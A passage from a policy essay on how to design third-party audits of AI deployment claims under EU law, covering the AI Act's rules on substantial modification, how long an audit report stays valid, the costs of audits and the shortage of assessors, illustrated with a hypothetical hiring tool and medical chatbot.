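A rule for system cards could avoid New York's problem fairly easily. Illinois already uses developers' revenue and the computing power they use in training to decide who needs an audit, which leaves developers less discretion than a test of how much recruiters rely on a score. But the same problem could return if developers decided which of their statements count as deployment claims, so the rule would have to leave that decision to the auditor.

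Conformity files are more exposed to null compliance, because the provider of a hiring tool can exempt itself by concluding that the tool poses no significant risk. Researchers could count the registered exemptions, which they couldn't do in New York, but they would have trouble checking whether the exemptions were justified without seeing the providers' reasons.

The Digital Services Act is the closest model for what should happen after a bad finding. Its weakness is that a company can decline to act on the finding and switch to a more cautious auditor. A rule for AI could require the new auditor to report on every finding that the previous one left unresolved. Auditors could also use "undecided" to avoid a difficult opinion, as the platforms' auditors used investigations, so they should have to state whether they asked for the missing evidence.

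A company's reply to an audit would be more useful if someone checked it. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes that a company send a record of its fixes to both its assessor and the assessor's overseer. The assessor would then retest the system and check whether the fixes had caused new faults. The public would get a statement of the result, its limits and the scope of the assessment. The vendor of the CV tool, for example, might have to test it on more older applicants or withdraw the claim about them, and the auditor would confirm that it had done so.

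PIP's lesson applies most directly to conformity files, because the product a file describes can differ from the one customers receive. The medical chatbot would go through the reformed system, but internal control involves no outside visits. A vendor could test its CV tool with an expensive model and sell it with a cheaper one, or its supplier could change the model without telling anyone. But software is easier to check than an implant. An auditor could buy an ordinary subscription, run a sample of the original test cases without warning, and compare the results with those in the file.

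None of the three regimes offers good evidence about buyers. *Null Compliance* recorded what employers posted and what job seekers encountered, but not whether any employer dropped a tool after a bad audit. The platform audits mostly concern free services, and PIP's patients had no critical report to read. The claim that a clinic would keep its nurse after reading an "undecided" finding is therefore plausible but untested.

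OpenAI, too, will soon be subject to compulsory platform audits. The Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine in August 2026, and the service has until the end of December to comply with the added duties, according to Telecompaper's *ChatGPT, Roblox, Reddit designated under EU's Digital Services Act*. Its auditor will check compliance with the Digital Services Act, not the claims in OpenAI's system cards. But the first report will show whether the auditor is willing to give an opinion on how a language model behaves. The platforms' auditors declined to give one on recommendation algorithms.

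## How long would a report stay valid, and what would it cost?

An audit finding applies to the version that the auditor tested, and AI products change often. Suppose an auditor has confirmed that the medical chatbot recognises at least 98% of emergencies. Any of these changes could make that finding wrong:

- The company replaces the underlying model with a newer one.
- It instructs the chatbot to keep replies short, and the chatbot stops telling people to call an ambulance.
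- It lets the chatbot read patients' records, and an old diagnosis distracts it from a new symptom.
- It adds a filter for questions about overdoses, which also blocks a message from someone who has taken too many pills.
- It sells the chatbot to a children's hospital.

The filter was supposed to make the product safer, so the company might not see it as a reason to retest. Some of these changes might be harmless, but nobody would know without checking.

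### When the AI Act requires a new assessment

A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (Ferrario, 2026) notes that the AI Act's definition covers only unplanned changes that affect compliance or the intended purpose. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, the duty applies even if the provider sells no more copies and only the current deployer keeps using the system.

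The Act's preamble sets a lower threshold than the definition, calling for a new assessment when a change "may affect" compliance. It gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. The preamble suggests that a vendor that replaced the model in its CV tool would need a new assessment, though the vendor could argue from the definition that compliance was unaffected because the new model had passed the same tests. Under internal control, the vendor decides this itself, at least until an authority questions the decision.

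If a system continues to learn after it goes on sale, changes that the provider determined in advance and described in its technical file don't count as substantial modifications. The definition's wording seems to exempt planned changes to other systems too. For example, the CV vendor might write in its file that it will retrain the tool every quarter and withdraw any version that agrees with recruiters less than 85% of the time. But Ferrario thinks it's unrealistic to expect providers to anticipate every permissible change, especially with generative AI.

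An auditor of deployment claims couldn't simply adopt the Act's rule for when a new conformity assessment is needed. Planned retraining doesn't require one, but the 92% agreement rate was measured on the old version. If the retailer changes its hiring criteria, the finding no longer applies, even though the tool is the same. A new operating system might require a new assessment even if the tool makes the same recommendation on all 1,000 applications.

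Certificates from notified bodies also expire, after at most five years for Annex I products and four for Annex III systems, though the body can extend them after a reassessment. If a system stops meeting the requirements, the body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate unless the provider fixes the problem by a deadline. Internal control produces no certificate, so the CV tool's assessment would have no expiry date.

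### Replacing the model in the CV tool

Ferrario proposes a stricter test of whether a system is still the same. Three things have to match between the two dates: the system's function, the requirements it has to meet (its "trustworthiness profile"), and how well it meets them overall (its "trustworthiness level").

In one of the paper's examples, a hospital uses an AI system to sort emergency patients by priority. After a disease outbreak, the provider retrains the system overnight for about a month, adds fairness constraints and introduces a new kind of explanation. Accuracy stays stable and the provider insists that the system is the same, but many clinicians disagree. Under Ferrario's test, the new constraints and explanations alter the profile, so the clinicians are right unless the provider had planned for these changes. The hospital's own engineers have also modified the system without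 the provider's direct oversight, so an audit of the provider's version might not describe the one in the emergency department.

If the vendor of the CV tool replaces its model, the function stays the same because the tool still recommends whom to interview. The profile also stays the same if the vendor keeps its metrics and thresholds, but the level is unknown until someone reruns the tests.

Suppose the new version agrees with recruiters on 96% of all applications, up from 92%, but on only 79% of those from people over 55, down from 83%. Ferrario recommends combining several measures into one level, because reacting to every small drop would cause needless reassessments. If the vendor's level were the average of these two rates, it would be 87.5% both times:

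(92 + 83) / 2 = (96 + 79) / 2 = 87.5

The tool would count as the same system even though the evidence for the claim about older applicants had weakened. Ferrario doesn't prescribe an average, and a rule with a separate minimum for each group would detect the drop. An audit report should compare versions claim by claim, since a buyer may rely on only one of them.

Ferrario presents this as a conceptual framework and hasn't tried it on a real assessment, but the paper includes a practical checklist. Under it, anyone who decides two systems are the same should record the reasons, which evidence carries over, how long the decision is valid and what would trigger a new check. The checklist could also save money if a vendor sells one tool under several brand names. According to Ferrario, the AI Act has no criterion of its own for deciding when evidence about one copy applies to another.

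### New models within three months

OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model version less than three months after the previous one. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic published its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 at the start of September and the card for their 5.2 versions in November.

Some outside reviews fit easily into that interval. Apollo tested Astra in three days, and METR and Redwood spent three weeks on OpenAI's monitoring system. Deeper reviews, such as Apollo's four-month pilot or an audit at the second level of assurance in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which takes months, don't fit. Publication adds time. METR and Redwood started on 21 July, and METR published its account in October, at least ten weeks later. If a review of GPT-6 Astra had begun on release day and taken as long from start to publication, it would have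 appeared in mid-November at the earliest, the same month as GPT-6.2 Astra.

A report on the old model can still be useful after a new release, because the chatbot company can stay with GPT-6 Astra for as long as OpenAI offers it. Smaller products are also much quicker to retest. An auditor with the retailer's files could probably rerun the CV tool on 1,000 applications within a day.

### Keeping a report up to date

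The strictest rule would require a new full report after every change. Buyers would always know which version the report covered, but a vendor might put off a useful fix to avoid another audit.

A review limited to changes would be faster because the auditor would retest only the claims that a change could affect. But small losses could add up. If the auditor allowed each version to score up to two percentage points below the previous one, five updates could take the CV tool from 92% agreement to 82%, below the required 85%. The auditor could prevent this by comparing each version with the one that went through the full audit.

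The auditor also has to test the claim the employer relies on, which is that the new version still agrees with the recruiters at least 85% of the time. If the true rate is around 92%, this could take far fewer applications than showing that the old and new versions are equally accurate within two points. By the formula that Singh used for compressed models, that comparison would take about 1,550 applications if the versions differ in whether they match the recruiters on 10% of applications.

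An automatic expiry date is simple to enforce and catches changes that nobody noticed, such as a gradual shift in who applies for jobs. But a report valid for a year can become wrong the day after it is issued. The AI Act's four-year limit would be far too long for a frontier model. A model family with a new release every three months would release 16 versions in that time.

Continuous checks could fill the gap. The vendor would run an agreed test every week and send the auditor the results. The auditor would return if the interval no longer lay above 85%, or if people over 55 made up more than a third of applicants. These checks would miss any problem that the test doesn't measure. Repeated testing also gives a poor product more chances to pass by luck. If ten successive versions each had a true agreement rate of exactly 85%, each would have about a 2.5% chance of getting an interval entirely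 above 85%. The chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 22%

That calculation assumes a fresh sample each time. If the vendor reused the same applications, it could tune the tool to them, so the auditor should withhold some of them from the vendor.

For the CV tool, the best arrangement is probably a full audit once a year, continuous checks in between, and a limited review whenever a check fails or the model changes.

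### Official cost estimates

The European Commission's estimates cover the cost of complying with the AI Act, not the cost of an audit report on deployment claims. In a draft impact assessment, the Commission estimated that meeting the requirements would cost a one-off €6,000–7,000 for each AI application, and that verifying compliance would cost another €3,000–7,500. The Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board gave the draft a negative opinion. In a 2021 summary, the Commission estimated a total compliance cost of €100–500 million by 2025, or up to 4–5% of investment in high-risk AI, excluding verification.

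A study for the impact assessment, quoted in Tech Monitor, put the cost of setting up a quality-management system and going through conformity assessment for one product at €193,000–330,050, plus €71,400 a year to maintain compliance. The initial cost alone is roughly 20 times the draft's combined figure of €9,000–14,500. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation used the study to argue that a small business could face costs of up to €400,000, which is about the sum of the top of the range and one year's upkeep.

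The think tank CEPS (2021) called Mueller's estimate too high. According to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Commission staff defended leaving quality-management systems out of the official estimate. They said most companies making AI systems already had one, so including the cost would be "misleading". That seems reasonable for the chatbot company, since makers of medical devices usually need such a system anyway, but it is less convincing for a small vendor of hiring software. All these figures predate the final Act and its 2026 amendments.

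The draft's day rates allow a rough guess at the cost of audit reports. The Commission assumed €1,000–2,000 a day for auditing a quality-management system. Suppose a full audit of the CV tool takes ten days, a limited review takes two, and the vendor updates the tool every month:

| Arrangement | Auditor's days per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Full report for every version | 120 | €120,000–240,000 |
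| One full report and 11 limited reviews | 32 | €32,000–64,000 |
| One full report, continuous checks and two limited reviews | 14 | €14,000–28,000, plus the cost of the checks |
| One full report that expires after a year | 10 | €10,000–20,000 |

The numbers of days are made up, and AI specialists may well charge more today. But how often the auditor has to return clearly affects the cost more than the exact day rate does. Auditing frontier models would cost much more, since METR used about $400,000 of computing credits on the Hugging Face investigation alone.

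### A shortage of assessors

It isn't clear how many notified bodies member states have designated under the AI Act, but some companies are preparing for the role. The Dutch accreditation council has accredited the German testing company DEKRA and the British standards body BSI (2026) to assess biometric AI. BSI's accreditation, from March 2026, is temporary. Accreditation confirms that a body is competent, but the body can't issue certificates under the Act until a member state designates it.

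Team-NB, the association of Europe's notified bodies for medical devices, warned in May 2026 that designation procedures might not start until early 2027. That would leave less than two years to designate the bodies and then assess every medical device that contains high-risk AI, and Team-NB expects bottlenecks. Its members would benefit from an easier designation procedure, but the European Commission also cited delays in designating assessment bodies when it proposed the amendments in November 2025. Its presentation of the proposal listed a "risk of a gap in availability of notified bodies" when the rules start.

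The amendments only partly remove that risk. According to the preamble to the European Union's amending regulation, existing notified bodies can assess AI in products for 18 months from 27 July 2026, so this power would end about six months before the product rules apply. The article itself sets only the January 2028 deadline for applying for designation, and doesn't specify whether these bodies may continue working while they wait for a decision.

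Public authorities are short of people too. The EU unit that evaluates AI models has 36 people (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), while Apollo's pilot at OpenAI alone will occupy six.

A requirement covering every high-risk system from the first day would therefore probably produce long queues or hurried reports. Auditors of deployment claims wouldn't have to be notified bodies, so other firms could do some of the work. Someone would have to check that those firms were competent, though. Phasing the requirement in by sector would give the supply of auditors time to grow.

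### Who pays, and what small firms could skip

The vendor would normally pay for the report and pass on the cost. A €20,000 audit costs €20 per customer for a vendor with 1,000 customers, but €2,000 for one with ten. Deployers should pay for checks made necessary by their own changes, such as a hospital rewriting the chatbot's instructions. The European Union's amending regulation lets the AI Office recover the full cost of its supervision from companies that have broken the rules. An authority could similarly pay for unannounced audits and bill only the vendors whose claims failed.

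EU lawmakers have tried to reduce the burden on small firms without lowering the standard of protection. Small and medium-sized companies with no partner or linked companies can meet parts of the quality-management requirements in a simplified way, and the European Commission has promised guidelines on which parts. According to eeNews Europe, the Commission's proposal to simplify documentation for smaller firms was supposed to save €225 million a year. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026) called the savings estimates for the whole package "overly simplistic and one-sided".

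An audit rule could take the same approach by letting small vendors use a short standard form, reuse one report for near-identical products, and pay part of the fee with public funds. Smaller companies will get priority access to the EU's planned sandbox at the AI Office, so some could have supervised testing there before paying for an audit.

The amount of evidence required for a claim shouldn't depend on the size of the company. A vendor with five employees needs as many applications from people over 55 as a vendor with 5,000 employees needs to support the same claim. If the smaller vendor can't afford to collect them, it can make a narrower claim and pay for a smaller audit.
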